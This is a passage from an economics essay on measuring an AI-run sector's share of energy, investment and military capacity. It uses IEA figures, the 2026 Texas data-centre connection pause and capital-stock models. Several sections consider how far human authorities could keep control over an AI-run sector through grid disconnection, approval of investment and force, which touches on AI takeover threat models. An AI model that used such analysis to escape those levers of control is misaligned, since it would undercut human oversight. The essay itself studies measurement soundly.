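its share of the total at the start × (its growth rate ÷ the total's growth rate).

Data centres' share of the growth in world electricity use in 2025 is 1.5 percent × 17 ÷ 3, or 8.5 percent. This share gets larger as growth in total use slows. If data centres in some country add 10 terawatt-hours while other users save 9, the total rises by 1, and data centres account for 1,000 percent of the growth. A utility deciding where to build power lines needs these growth figures, but measuring how much of the physical economy an industry takes up requires its share of total use. For data centres, the closest available measure is their 0.4 percent share of final energy.

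### Energy outside the data centre, and tasks per kilowatt-hour

None of these figures measures the AI-run sector's share of energy use, just as AI GDP does not measure that sector's value added. To measure the sector's energy use, a statistician would have to classify energy users by how they operate, which meters don't record.

AI also changes energy use in the rest of the economy. The IEA estimates that faster growth due to AI could make world energy demand 1 to 4 percent higher in 2035 than it would otherwise be. Even the low end is more than twice the 0.4 percent that data centres use now. Most of the extra energy would go to factories, offices and homes, so the human-run sector's share of it would depend on who ran the factories and offices by then.

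Greater efficiency lets a sector do more with the same share of energy. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025. With the same mix of tasks, those centres could have completed 15 times as many as the year before. But people also moved to harder tasks, such as generating video or running AI agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Electricity use alone therefore doesn't measure how much work the centres did.

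The two-sector economy shows how far this can distort a comparison. If AI-run output comes to need 0.1 kilowatt-hours per unit instead of 1, the AI-run sector uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours in year 2 and care uses 200. Care, the human-run sector, then accounts for 17 percent of electricity use instead of 2 percent, although both sectors produce the same amount as before.

A sector can also matter a great deal while using very little energy. The IEA estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. That is about 0.014 percent of world electricity, yet whoever ran such a system would choose much of what people read. An aluminium smelter can draw as much electricity as a large AI data centre, but it has no comparable effect on people's opinions.

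### Adding hectares to gigawatt-hours

Electricity is only one resource, and a sector can have a large part of one and a small part of another. Suppose the human-run sector uses 90 of a country's 100 hectares of land and 30 of its 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity. To combine these into one share, someone has to decide how much a hectare counts relative to a gigawatt-hour:

| Weights | Human-run share of resources |
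|---|---|
| A hectare counts nine times as much as a gigawatt-hour | 84% |
| Both count the same | 60% |
| A gigawatt-hour counts nine times as much as a hectare | 36% |

Weighting resources by market prices, the obvious choice, would make the combined share depend on prices again, which physical units were supposed to prevent. If new data centres push up the price of electricity, the human-run sector's combined share falls, even if the sector keeps all the land and electricity it had.

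The same problem exists on a smaller scale within energy. A kilowatt-hour of electricity can run a computer, unlike a kilowatt-hour of heat in warm water. A gas-fired power station burns roughly two kilowatt-hours of gas to make one of electricity, so counting the fuel burned in power stations instead of the energy delivered to customers raises data centres' measured share. Time and place also matter, since a kilowatt-hour may be worth far more to a household on a freezing night than on a mild afternoon.

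It is therefore better to report each resource separately. Computing capacity should be one of them because AI systems depend on it directly. The IEA has tracked 93 data centres built specifically for AI, and Asianet Newsable reports that their estimated capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026. That is about 14 percent of the world's data-centre capacity, but probably a larger share of its computing, because newer chips do more work per watt. The sites should reach about 50 gigawatts once complete. Much less data is available on water and land. When Texas reviewed its proposed data centres in 2026, officials had to ask the developers how much water the sites would use.

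### Who could stop the connections in Texas

The Texas review also illustrates the difference between using electricity and controlling it. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates most of the state's grid. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that by August 2026 ERCOT was evaluating requests to connect more than 474 gigawatts of new demand, about 90 percent of it from data centres. Requests from data centres alone came to nearly five times the highest demand the grid had ever met, which was 91 gigawatts, though developers will never build many of these projects.

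On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered a "comprehensive verification and audit" of the projects before any more could go ahead. Akin Gump's *Texas Pauses Data Center Interconnections Pending Statewide Audit* (2026) notes that he addressed the order to ERCOT and the state's Public Utility Commission, which supervises it. ERCOT expected to hold 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centres, for several months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott's data center construction pause will take 'several months'*. The pause stopped approvals, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the commission let ERCOT keep processing projects during the audit.

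In September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving data-centre permits too. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that in October two campaign groups noticed some construction permits were still going through. The regulator said it had suspended them, then shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper so that staff could review each case.

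Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. The environmental regulator resumed its reviews later that month, before she took office. It has since approved an air-pollution permit for a 24-billion-dollar SpaceX data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. ERCOT was due to report its full findings to the commission on 10 December.

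Abbott's August order changed whether data centres could get more electricity, not how much they were already using. He made that decision as an elected official, without owning or using any of the electricity himself, so a measure of use would have missed his power entirely. Texas law also applies to data centres after they have connected. A 2025 statute requires users of 75 megawatts or more to disclose information and reduce their demand when necessary (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). O'Donovan, in *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom*, reports that after a 2021 winter storm in which more than 200 people died, legislators wanted the grid operator to be able to cut off data centres in an emergency.

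Legal control can be measured as the share of a sector's electricity that a public authority may interrupt. Suppose data centres in a region draw 10 gigawatts, of which 8 go to large sites that the grid operator may disconnect, 1 goes to sites too small for the rule, and 1 comes from generators that the companies own. The share is then 80 percent. This figure is more relevant to control than the sector's share of electricity use, but it measures only what the law allows. An order works only if it reaches the people and software that carry it out, as the permits that got through in October showed.

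A right to disconnect may also become harder to use. Tyler Norris, a fellow at Duke University whom O'Donovan interviewed, expects pressure to cut data centres first in a shortage unless they serve a critical national security function. If hospitals, banks and the army come to depend on AI systems, more sites will be able to claim a similar exception. The right would still cover 80 percent on paper, but people would dare to switch off less of it. Texas also tested its authority on human-run companies that had good reason to obey, so the case is weak evidence of how an AI-run sector would respond.

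### How much energy a small income can buy

A sector's share of energy and physical resources doesn't depend on prices in the way its share of real output does. But the sector still has to pay for its energy, so its share of money limits its share of energy.

Write E for all the energy an economy uses in a year, E<sub>A</sub> for the part used by the AI-run sector, and p for the price, which is the same for every buyer. The sector's energy bill is p × E<sub>A</sub>. It can't be larger than the sector's revenue, R, plus the money it raises from outside investors and lenders, F:

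p × E<sub>A</sub> ≤ R + F.

Dividing both sides by total spending on energy, p × E, gives

E<sub>A</sub> ÷ E ≤ (R + F) ÷ (p × E).

If energy costs 6 percent of GDP, and the AI-run sector has revenue equal to 1 percent of GDP and no outside finance, it can buy at most one sixth of the energy, and only if it spends nothing on chips, buildings or repairs. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2025, electricity cost about 4 percent of the value of AI output. A sector that spent 4 percent of its revenue on energy would get about 0.7 percent of the energy.

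The nominal share therefore limits how much energy a sector can buy, which the earlier comparisons of prices and quantities left out. In year 2 of the two-sector economy, at an elasticity of 0.5, the AI-run sector makes 10,000 of the 10,100 units but receives only 0.99 percent of spending. If energy cost 6 percent of GDP, the sector could afford at most about a sixth of it. For the sector to use 98 percent of the electricity, as in the first example of this section, electricity would have to cost no more than about 1 percent of GDP. Care's high price leaves the AI-run sector with less money to bid for energy.

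The limit is sensitive to both sides of the fraction:

| AI-run revenue plus outside finance | Energy costs 6% of GDP | Energy costs 3% of GDP | Energy costs 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of GDP | 17% | 33% | no limit |
| 2% of GDP | 33% | 67% | no limit |
| 4% of GDP | 67% | no limit | no limit |

Cheaper energy raises the limit on the share a sector can buy. If solar panels halve the price of energy and people use the same amount, energy's cost falls from 6 to 3 percent of GDP, and a sector with the same income can buy twice as large a share. A discount for large users also raises the limit, since a sector that pays half the average price can buy twice as much as the formula allows. Scarcity lowers the limit if higher prices increase total spending on energy and the sector's income doesn't rise with it.

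Outside finance can matter more than revenue while a sector is growing. The IEA says data-centre investment has become too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so construction will need a great deal of money from capital markets. Investors who expect large profits later can let a sector use far more energy than its sales would pay for, but they can also stop funding it. If energy costs 6 percent of GDP, a sector with revenue equal to 1 percent of GDP and outside finance equal to 2 percent could buy at most half of the energy. If it lost that finance and energy costs stayed the same, it could buy at most a sixth.

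A sector that generates its own electricity pays the production cost, which may be above or below the market price. For now, developers in the United States are turning to on-site gas generators mostly because grid connections are slow. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site supply requires 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030. Running at full power all year, those generators would produce at most about 240 terawatt-hours, less than a quarter of what data centres may be using by then.

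If an AI-run sector could build its own power stations, including the machines and materials for them, it would need to buy almost nothing, so its revenue would no longer limit its energy use. It would still need land, and public authorities could still refuse it permits. A data centre in Texas that never connects to the grid doesn't need the approval that Abbott paused in August, but if it burns gas it needs an air-pollution permit, and in September he told the environmental regulator to withhold those permits.

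## Measuring the share of investment

Outside finance lets a growing sector use more energy than its own sales could pay for, and much of that money goes into buildings and machines. The national accounts define investment as spending on things that producers will use for more than a year. Investment helps gauge a sector's future weight because a machine bought this year will still be producing in later years. A sector with 5 percent of output and 30 percent of investment will probably have more than 5 percent of output before long. How much more depends partly on how fast its machines wear out.

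### From investment to capital

A sector's capital stock is the value of all the buildings, equipment and software it has in use. From one year to the next it changes according to

K<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − δ) × K<sub>t</sub> + I<sub>t</sub>,

where K<sub>t</sub> is the stock at the start of year t and I<sub>t</sub> is that year's gross investment, meaning all purchases, including replacements. The depreciation rate δ (delta) is the part of the stock's value that disappears each year as equipment wears out or becomes outdated. Economists call this equation the law of motion for capital. If investment stays the same every year, the stock settles at the level where purchases only just replace what wears out. There I = δ × K, so K = I ÷ δ.

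Suppose an economy invests 10 a year. Until now all of it has gone to the human-run sector, whose capital loses 5 percent of its value a year, so that sector's stock has settled at 10 ÷ 0.05, or 200. From now on the AI-run sector receives 3 of the 10, but its equipment loses 20 percent of its value a year.

| After | AI-run capital | Human-run capital | AI-run share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
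| 1 year | 3.0 | 197.0 | 1.5% |
| 5 years | 10.1 | 186.4 | 5.1% |
| 10 years | 13.4 | 175.9 | 7.1% |
| 20 years | 14.8 | 161.5 | 8.4% |
| In the long run | 15 | 140 | 9.7% |

The AI-run sector takes 30 percent of investment for ever and ends up with 15 out of 155, or about 10 percent of the capital stock. By then it spends its whole 3 a year on replacements. To hold 30 percent of the capital, it would need about 63 percent of investment. (If all investment grew by 5 percent a year, more of the stock would be recent, and the AI-run share would settle at about 15 percent.)

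### When fast replacement helps

A sector with 10 percent of the capital can account for much more than 10 percent of production. Investors buy equipment only if they expect it to earn back the value it loses, plus a return. If they want a return of 5 percent a year, AI-run capital, which loses a fifth of its value every year, must earn 25 a year per 100 of capital. Human-run capital, which loses 5 percent, must earn 10. The AI-run sector's capital of 15 then earns 3.75 a year, and the human-run sector's 140 earns 14. The AI-run sector therefore receives 21 percent of the income from capital, which is a better guide to what its equipment contributes in a year than its 10 percent of the stock.

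Fast replacement also brings in better equipment sooner. Suppose the AI-run sector has 10 machines and replaces them over five years, while the human-run sector has 90 and replaces them over twenty. Every five years, a new design appears that does twice as much work as the last. Just before each new design arrives, all the AI-run machines are of the latest type, but the human-run sector has equal numbers of the last four types, and its average machine does less than half as much work as the latest. The AI-run sector therefore does 19 percent of the work with 10 percent of the machines.

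The rate at which AI equipment loses value is uncertain. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, assume 25 percent a year, which corresponds to a four-year life, and 7 percent for all other capital. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) assumes 10 percent for AI. Steady investment of 155 billion dollars a year, the amount five large technology companies spent in 2022, supports a stock of 620 billion dollars at 25 percent and 1.55 trillion at 10 percent.

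The companies' accounts are not conclusive evidence of how long servers last. Microsoft and Alphabet raised the assumed life of their servers from four years to six in 2022 and 2023. Amazon went from three years to six in stages, then cut some equipment back to five in 2025 because AI technology was moving so quickly. Companies have a reason to prefer a longer assumed life because it raises reported profits.

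### 755 billion dollars in 2026

Since the US accounts don't separate AI from other products, analysts have to estimate AI investment from several sources. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) review the public ones in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note. The capital spending that technology companies report includes projects unrelated to AI and increasingly leaves out data centres that they lease. Construction statistics cover the buildings but not the servers inside, which are worth more. Equipment statistics cover the servers but also ordinary office computers. Some analysts extend the trend from before 2023 and count all investment above it as AI, but the trend becomes less reliable the further they extend it.

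Wachter and Wachter use company reports from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) | 2027 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, billion dollars | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Relative to US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |
| Relative to US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Private fixed investment covers buildings, equipment, software and research paid for by firms and households, but not by the state. Most of the 2026 figures come from guidance the companies gave in the first half of the year, and Amazon and Alphabet have raised their plans since. No company had issued guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated the figures for that year from contracts, leases and statements in company filings. The widely repeated 19 percent is therefore a projection.

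The figure also isn't strictly a share, because the companies' spending is worldwide while the total covers only US investment. Epoch AI uses 70 percent as a rough figure for the US part of such spending. On that basis, the five companies account for a little under 10 percent of US private fixed investment in 2026, or 1.7 percent of GDP, and about 13 percent of private fixed investment in 2027. Goldman Sachs projects a similar level for 2026, with US AI investment at 1.9 percent of GDP, as *How Has AI Changed The Economy?* (Zitron, 2026) quotes from the Wall Street Journal.

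The denominator is also uncertain. Wachter and Wachter assume that total private investment grows by 3 percent a year, so all other investment shrinks as AI spending rises sharply. If other investment grew by 3 percent instead, the share would be 17 percent rather than 19. Including companies outside the five would increase the share. Adding xAI and the smaller data-centre operators raises the 2027 spending estimate to about 1,220 billion.

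Part of the increase reflects higher prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), another Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that memory chips and other direct inputs to data centres have become more expensive. Meta gave component prices as one reason for raising its 2026 budget. Dividing one chained-dollar investment figure by another wouldn't correct for this, because the result isn't a valid share.

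Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, prices a 200-megawatt AI data centre at about 8.2 billion dollars, two thirds of it for computing equipment. US developers have announced or planned up to 200 gigawatts, which would cost 8.2 trillion dollars at that price. Spread over 2025 to 2032, that is about 2.8 percent of GDP a year, more than the 2.4 percent that railroads averaged between 1865 and 1890. Zitron objects that six of the eight years are forecasts. The comparison sets a completed boom against plans, which developers often drop. But the 8.2 trillion covers equipping each site only once, and chips from 2026 may need replacing before 2032.

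### What 19 percent of investment would build

Even if the 2027 estimate is right and AI receives 19 percent of investment that year, it would have only around 3 percent of the capital. Under the law of motion with 25 percent depreciation, the five companies' stock grows from 620 billion dollars in 2022 to about 2.2 trillion by the end of 2027. Wachter and Wachter put all other US private capital at about 65 trillion in 2022. If AI kept receiving 19 percent of investment forever, at the same depreciation rates, its share of capital would settle at about 6 percent.

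Wachter and Wachter also run the calculation backwards, to find out what companies must expect for their spending to make sense. Suppose they suddenly want a stock x times as large as their original 620 billion. Between 2024 and 2027 they have to buy the increase, replace a quarter of the old stock in the first year, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three. Their spending over the four years adds up to 2,452 billion, so

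620 × (x − 1 + 0.25 + 0.75x) = 2,452,

which gives x = 2.7. In the model, the stock a company wants is proportional to its productivity, so the AI sector's productivity has to rise 2.7-fold for the spending to break even.

For 2029 and 2030, the model includes a 50 percent chance each year of another jump of the same size. The AI sector ends up with 8 percent of output if neither jump happens, 19 percent if one does and 39 percent if both do. The 50 percent figure is an assumption, used only because nobody knows how likely a jump is.

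Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* points out that the beliefs that would make firms' spending rational may be false. Telecom companies in the late 1990s also invested as if demand for their cables would arrive. The multiple also depends on the depreciation rate, and drops to 2.2 if AI capital loses 15 percent of its value a year.

In the scenario without further jumps, the companies need about 441 billion dollars a year after 2030 to maintain their stock, well under half of the 2027 estimate. The AI sector's share of investment would then fall sharply, while its share of output would stay at 8 percent, more than double its level before the boom. A sector's share of investment can be high simply because it is still building up its stock.

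### From 92 percent of growth to none

The most public argument about AI investment has been over how much of US growth in 2025 it produced:

| Estimate by | Period in 2025 | What it counts | AI's part of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman, Harvard | First half | Investment in information-processing equipment and software | 92% |
| Evercore ISI | First half | AI investment, before subtracting imports | 70% |
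| *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* | First half | Value added of technology industries | 40% |
| Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis | First nine months | Business spending, including software, computers and research | 39% |
| *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* | First nine months | Technology investment minus technology imports | about 20% |
| Joseph Politano, Apricitas Economics | Whole year | AI-related spending minus imports | about 9% |
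| Goldman Sachs | Whole year | AI investment minus imports | "basically zero" |

Furman's figure comes from the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Data center investment drives US economy growth*, and Evercore's from *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. The St. Louis estimate comes from Rubinton and Patro's (2026) *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* describes the dispute and reports the Politano and Goldman Sachs figures.

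Imports make the biggest difference. Suppose a country's GDP rises from 1,000 to 1,020 in a year when its spending on AI data centres rises from 20 to 30, and 8 of the extra 10 goes on foreign chips. If we count all the extra spending, AI accounts for half of the growth. But GDP excludes imports, which leaves 2, a tenth of the growth. According to The Spokesman-Review, computer equipment makes up about three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and much of it comes from abroad. For the same six months, Evercore's figure falls from 70 percent to roughly 20 percent once the firm subtracts imports.

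The choice of quarters matters almost as much. In the first quarter of 2025, US GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 percent while businesses rushed to import goods ahead of new tariffs. It then grew at annual rates of 3.8 and 4.3 percent in the next two quarters. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* puts the contribution of technology investment, net of imports, at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points in those three quarters. By these rounded figures, technology investment accounted for 28 percent of growth in the first half of the year, 15 percent over the first nine months and 5 percent in the third quarter alone. The denominator of Furman's 92 percent includes the weak first quarter.

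Van Nieuwerburgh attributes essentially all fourth-quarter growth to AI infrastructure, and told Columbia Business School that "we'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers". Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate of about a fifth, but it covers growth over the whole year to that quarter.

The categories differ too. Furman's category includes every payroll program and office laptop that a business bought. Rubinton says that 39 percent is probably the maximum, because some of the spending had nothing to do with AI.

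Subtracting imports can also remove too much from GDP. When an American company designs a chip, has it made in Taiwan and sells it to a data centre in Ohio, the import price includes the American design. If statisticians don't record the income from that design as an export, they subtract it from GDP and never add it back. Fortune (2025) reports an earlier Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had added 160 billion dollars to the US economy since 2022, but that official GDP had included only 45 billion of that.

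None of these figures shows how the economy would have done without AI. Furman himself said that growth would probably not have been near zero without it. Without the data centres, some of the builders and electricians would have worked on other projects, and cheaper credit might have helped other firms. In the example, if these workers would otherwise have built houses worth 2, AI's effect on growth that year was zero. AI's effect can also be larger than the direct spending. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reports an Oxford Economics estimate of about one third of growth, in a discussion that also includes what households spend when AI shares make them richer.

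The gross figures help estimate how many orders would disappear if technology companies stopped building, including orders to factories in Mexico and Vietnam. Someone forecasting American output and jobs needs the figures net of imports. The value-added figure also includes the services that existing data centres sell, so it is the closest of these to a share of current production.

Subtracting imports is a mistake, though, when measuring a sector's future weight, because a server from Mexico adds as much capacity to a data centre in Ohio as one from Texas. AI investment could therefore contribute "basically zero" to growth while the AI capital stock grew very fast. Growth figures also miss spending that stays level. If the five companies spent 755 billion dollars again in 2027, the direct contribution to growth would be about zero, but with 25 percent depreciation their capital stock would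 rise by 28 percent.

### Who approves the next order

Human boards approve the data centres and human lenders help pay for them, so very little, if any, of this spending is investment by an AI-run sector. The investment share shows where capacity is going, but not who controls it.

One party often pays for equipment that another uses. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the big cloud companies will need about 2.9 trillion dollars for extra computing from 2025 to 2028, and that outside investors will fund more than half of it. Meta at first owned all of Hyperion, a data-centre project costing about 30 billion dollars, then sold 80 percent of it. OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their computing through cloud companies, whose credit ratings lenders trust. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, warn that cloud services create a similar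 problem in the accounts. If a human-run hospital rents AI servers instead of buying them, the servers count as the cloud company's capital rather than the hospital's.

Fast depreciation gives the people who approve investment a good deal of power, because the AI-run sector needs their continued approval for new investment just to stay the same size. If they stopped all investment in the earlier example, the AI-run sector's capital would fall from 15 to about 5 in five years, while the human-run sector would keep more than three quarters of its capital.

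That power would weaken if the sector could pay for its own replacements. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* estimates that a modern rack of AI servers costs about 4.5 million dollars to install and 0.2 million a year to run, and that cloud companies charge between 6.6 and 10.1 million a year for one. At those prices, a rack in constant use pays for itself within a year. Large customers negotiate discounts and prices may fall, but a sector with anything like these returns wouldn't need lenders for long. Human managers currently decide what to do with the earnings, but AI systems would make that decision in an AI-run firm.

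Competition may already limit how much people are choosing, since they approve every investment project but nobody decides the total. Wachter and Wachter note that when the winner takes most of the market, each company invests as if it might win, and together they build more than they would have agreed on.

To track who controls investment, a statistician would need to know how much of it AI systems approve without a person who could realistically refuse, and how much AI-run firms finance from their own earnings. Both are probably close to zero today, and either could rise a long way without changing AI's share of investment.

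## Measuring the share of military capacity

A board that refuses to approve another data centre relies on courts to uphold its refusal and on officers to enforce the courts' judgments. Income depends on enforcement too. In year 2 of the two-sector economy, at an elasticity of 0.5, carers receive 99 percent of all income. If whoever commands the army and the police takes half of the carers' income, the carers keep 49.5 percent of the total, although no price or quantity has changed.

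Force can override income and property, so military capacity, meaning the ability to coerce others or resist their coercion, needs its own measure. No country has an AI-run army to test such a measure on, but scholars of international relations have spent decades measuring the power of states. They had to choose between money, real quantities and physical counts, and they have checked their choices against the outcomes of wars and disputes.

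### Six shares averaged into one

Power has many dimensions, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes measuring it as "fraught with methodological difficulty". Scholars have mostly relied on composite proxies. The standard one is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War project, which collects data on conflicts since 1816. For each year it takes a country's share of the world total in six things and averages them:

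CINC = (military spending + military personnel + iron and steel production + energy consumption + total population + urban population) ÷ 6.

When an index averages six components equally, a country with 12 percent of the world's military spending and 3 percent of each other component scores 4.5 percent, the same as a country with 12 percent of the world's steel and 3 percent of each other component. The theory of war gives no reason to treat a percentage point of steel as equal to a percentage point of soldiers. The equal weights are a convention, as is any rule for adding different resources together, such as hectares of land and gigawatt-hours of electricity.

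The convention does something odd when someone applies it to human-run and AI-run activity inside one country. Suppose the human-run side has all the people but little of anything else:

| Component | Human-run share |
|---|---|
| Military spending | 10% |
| Military personnel | 100% |
| Iron and steel production | 5% |
| Energy consumption | 5% |
| Total population | 100% |
| Urban population | 100% |
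| Average | 53% |

Three of the index's six components count people, not AI systems, so the human-run side can never score below 50 percent, even if it has no budget, steel or electricity. The index was built for a world in which a large population meant a large army and workforce, an assumption that is in doubt here.

### What is left after the bills

A large, poor population produces a lot in total but uses up most of it. Beckley therefore argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that gross indicators such as GDP and population are misleading, and that a country's power depends on its net resources, meaning its assets minus its liabilities. Nobody keeps full accounts of those liabilities, so as a shortcut he multiplies GDP by GDP per head. Of two countries with the same GDP, the one with fewer people then scores higher.

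Anders, Markowitz and Fariss (2020), in *Bread Before Guns or Butter*, do the subtraction directly. Their surplus domestic product is

GDP − (cost of survival per person × population).

The idea is that a government can't turn the food its people need into arms, at least not for long. Suppose country P has 100 million people and a GDP of 200 billion dollars, country Q has 10 million people and a GDP of 150 billion dollars, and survival costs 1,000 dollars per person per year.

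| Measure | P | Q | P's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, millions | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| GDP, billion dollars | 200 | 150 | 57% |
| Surplus domestic product, billion dollars | 100 | 140 | 42% |
| GDP × GDP per head (P = 1) | 1 | 5.6 | 15% |

P is far stronger by population but far weaker by Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per capita. Because GDP enters twice, this product lowers a poor country's score much more than the subtraction does. The product also has no natural unit, so it can be used to rank countries but not to show how many resources a country has to spare.

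Only the second of these measures, the subtraction, carries over to an AI-run sector, because GDP per head has no meaning for a sector without people. The subtraction works if it covers what machines need as well as what people need. Suppose each sector has a value added of 100, and replacing worn-out equipment takes 40 in the AI-run sector and 10 in the human-run one. That leaves 60 for the AI-run sector and 90 for the human-run one. Keeping the population alive costs another 30, and the result depends on which sector pays. If the human-run sector pays, each sector has a surplus of 60, and the human-run share is 50 percent. If the AI-run sector pays through taxes, its surplus falls to 30 while the human-run sector keeps 90, and the human-run share is 75 percent. The human-run sector therefore looks stronger when its people depend on the AI-run sector for food.

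### Cheap soldiers, expensive equipment

Military budgets are the obvious money measure, but comparing them across countries again raises the problem of relative prices. Chinese soldiers earn far less than American ones. VoxEU's *Why military purchasing power parity matters* explains that China's salary budget, converted into dollars at the market exchange rate, would pay for far fewer American troops than the Chinese troops it employs.

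The usual correction is a purchasing-power rate, which converts currencies according to what they buy at home. The World Economic Forum's *How much does China spend on its military?* (2015) puts China's military budget at 18 percent of the American one at market rates and 33 percent at purchasing-power rates. But the standard purchasing-power rates reflect average prices across the economy, and armies buy a different mix of goods and services. The choice of rate has changed estimates for China by as much as 200 percent, according to the University of Western Australia's *Debating defence budgets*.

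*The Real Military Balance* (Robertson 2022) uses defence budgets to build separate military exchange rates for 59 countries. The Economist, which worked with Robertson on its own estimates, describes the method in a passage quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Real Military Spending*. The method adjusts pay for differences in wages, and running costs for differences in the general price level. It leaves equipment at its dollar price because much of it is imported and its quality is hard to judge.

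Suppose country A spends 500 billion dollars on its military and country B spends 100 billion at market exchange rates. B's wages are a quarter of A's, and its general prices are half of A's.

| Country B's budget, billion dollars | At market rates | At A's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 40 | 160 |
| Running costs | 30 | 60 |
| Equipment | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 250 |

B's budget is 20 percent of A's at market rates and 50 percent in real terms. An economy-wide rate would double B's budget to 200 billion, which is too low. If B instead spent 60 billion on equipment and 20 billion on each of the other items, the real total would be 180 billion, and the 200 billion estimate would be too high.

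The 50 percent also depends on using A's prices. If A spends 200 billion on pay and 150 billion on each of the other two categories, its forces would cost 275 billion at B's prices, and B's 100 billion is 36 percent of that. The two percentages again correspond to Laspeyres and Paasche indexes, but with prices from two countries instead of two years.

Robertson finds that real military spending in many countries, including Russia and China, is well above the usual estimates based on either market exchange rates or economy-wide purchasing power. The American share of world military spending is "substantially diminished" as a result. The adjustment treats soldiers as equally useful even when some earn a quarter as much as others, so it may overstate the strength of an army of badly trained conscripts. The budgets may also be incomplete. *Military Expenditure* (2022), from the London research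 institute IISS, devotes a chapter to transparency and measurement problems in the Chinese and Russian figures.

An AI-run force has little payroll, so the main difficulty in measuring its share by spending is the price of equipment and software. Suppose a coastguard spends 90 million dollars on crewed patrols and 10 million on patrols by AI-run vessels, and an hour of either costs the same. The AI-run vessels then account for 10 percent of both spending and hours. If the cost of an AI-run hour falls to a tenth and the budget stays the same, they still account for 10 percent of spending but 53 percent of hours, a change that a legislature would miss if it watched only the budget.

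### Predicting who wins

A measure of power should help predict who gets their way. Beckley tested several measures by checking how often the side that scored higher won the wars and disputes of the past two centuries. His measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per head, did better than either GDP alone or CINC. This supports subtracting a country's costs from its total resources in some form, but it doesn't show that his product is the right form, because the test was based only on which side was ahead, not on the size of the lead.

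The capability ratio, the standard measure of relative military power, is one side's CINC score divided by the sum of both sides' scores. A country with a score of 6 percent facing one with 2 percent therefore has a ratio of 0.75. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the ratio predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to full wars, and found it "barely better than random guessing".

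The Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score was built as a replacement for the capability ratio, using the same underlying data. Instead of fixing the weights in advance, it uses machine learning to determine from the outcomes of past disputes how the two sides' components combine. It predicts outcomes better by an order of magnitude. Since the data are the same, much of the capability ratio's failure must come from its formula, which averages steel, soldiers and money and so loses most of the information they carry about who wins.

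An order-of-magnitude improvement may still be small, because the old measure was barely better than guessing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in every 1,000 disputes guessing gets 200 outcomes wrong, the old measure 198 and the new one 180. Compared with guessing, the new measure avoids 20 errors and the old one 2, a tenfold difference, but the new measure still gets 180 outcomes wrong. A high success rate can also be easy to reach. If 80 percent of disputes end in stalemate, anyone who always predicts a stalemate is right 80 percent of the time without knowing anything about either side.

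A better measure can still overturn a conclusion. Carroll and Kenkel repeated an earlier study of how conflict depends on the match between a state's power and the benefits it gets from existing arrangements. Using DOE scores, they found that conflict was always most likely when the state with the smallest benefits had most of the power, which contradicted the original finding. They also reran 18 other studies that use power as a control variable, and switching to DOE scores usually improved the fit, including on data not used to fit the models.

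Morelli, Ogliari and Hong (2023), in *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict*, apply a similar approach to groups inside a country, which is closer to the case of two sectors. They estimate the military power of ethnic groups from the groups' characteristics and the outcomes of civil conflicts in Africa and the Middle East, and find that an imbalance between a group's political and military power is crucial to how likely the group is to fight.

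Both results suggest a danger in an economy where people hold most of the income and legal rights but somebody else holds most of the force. The analogy is loose because ethnic groups have leaders and grievances, and nobody knows whether an AI-run force would have anything similar, though the people commanding it could.

### The fights that never happen

States avoid fights they expect to lose, which weakens all these tests. Suppose 100 countries each receive a demand from a neighbour that is far ahead on some index of power. Ninety give in before anyone mobilises. The other ten resist because they have something the index doesn't measure, such as mountains or a reliable ally, and five of them win. A dataset of disputes contains only those ten cases, where the index predicts the winner no better than a coin toss. Across all 100 demands, however, the side ranked stronger got its way 95 times.

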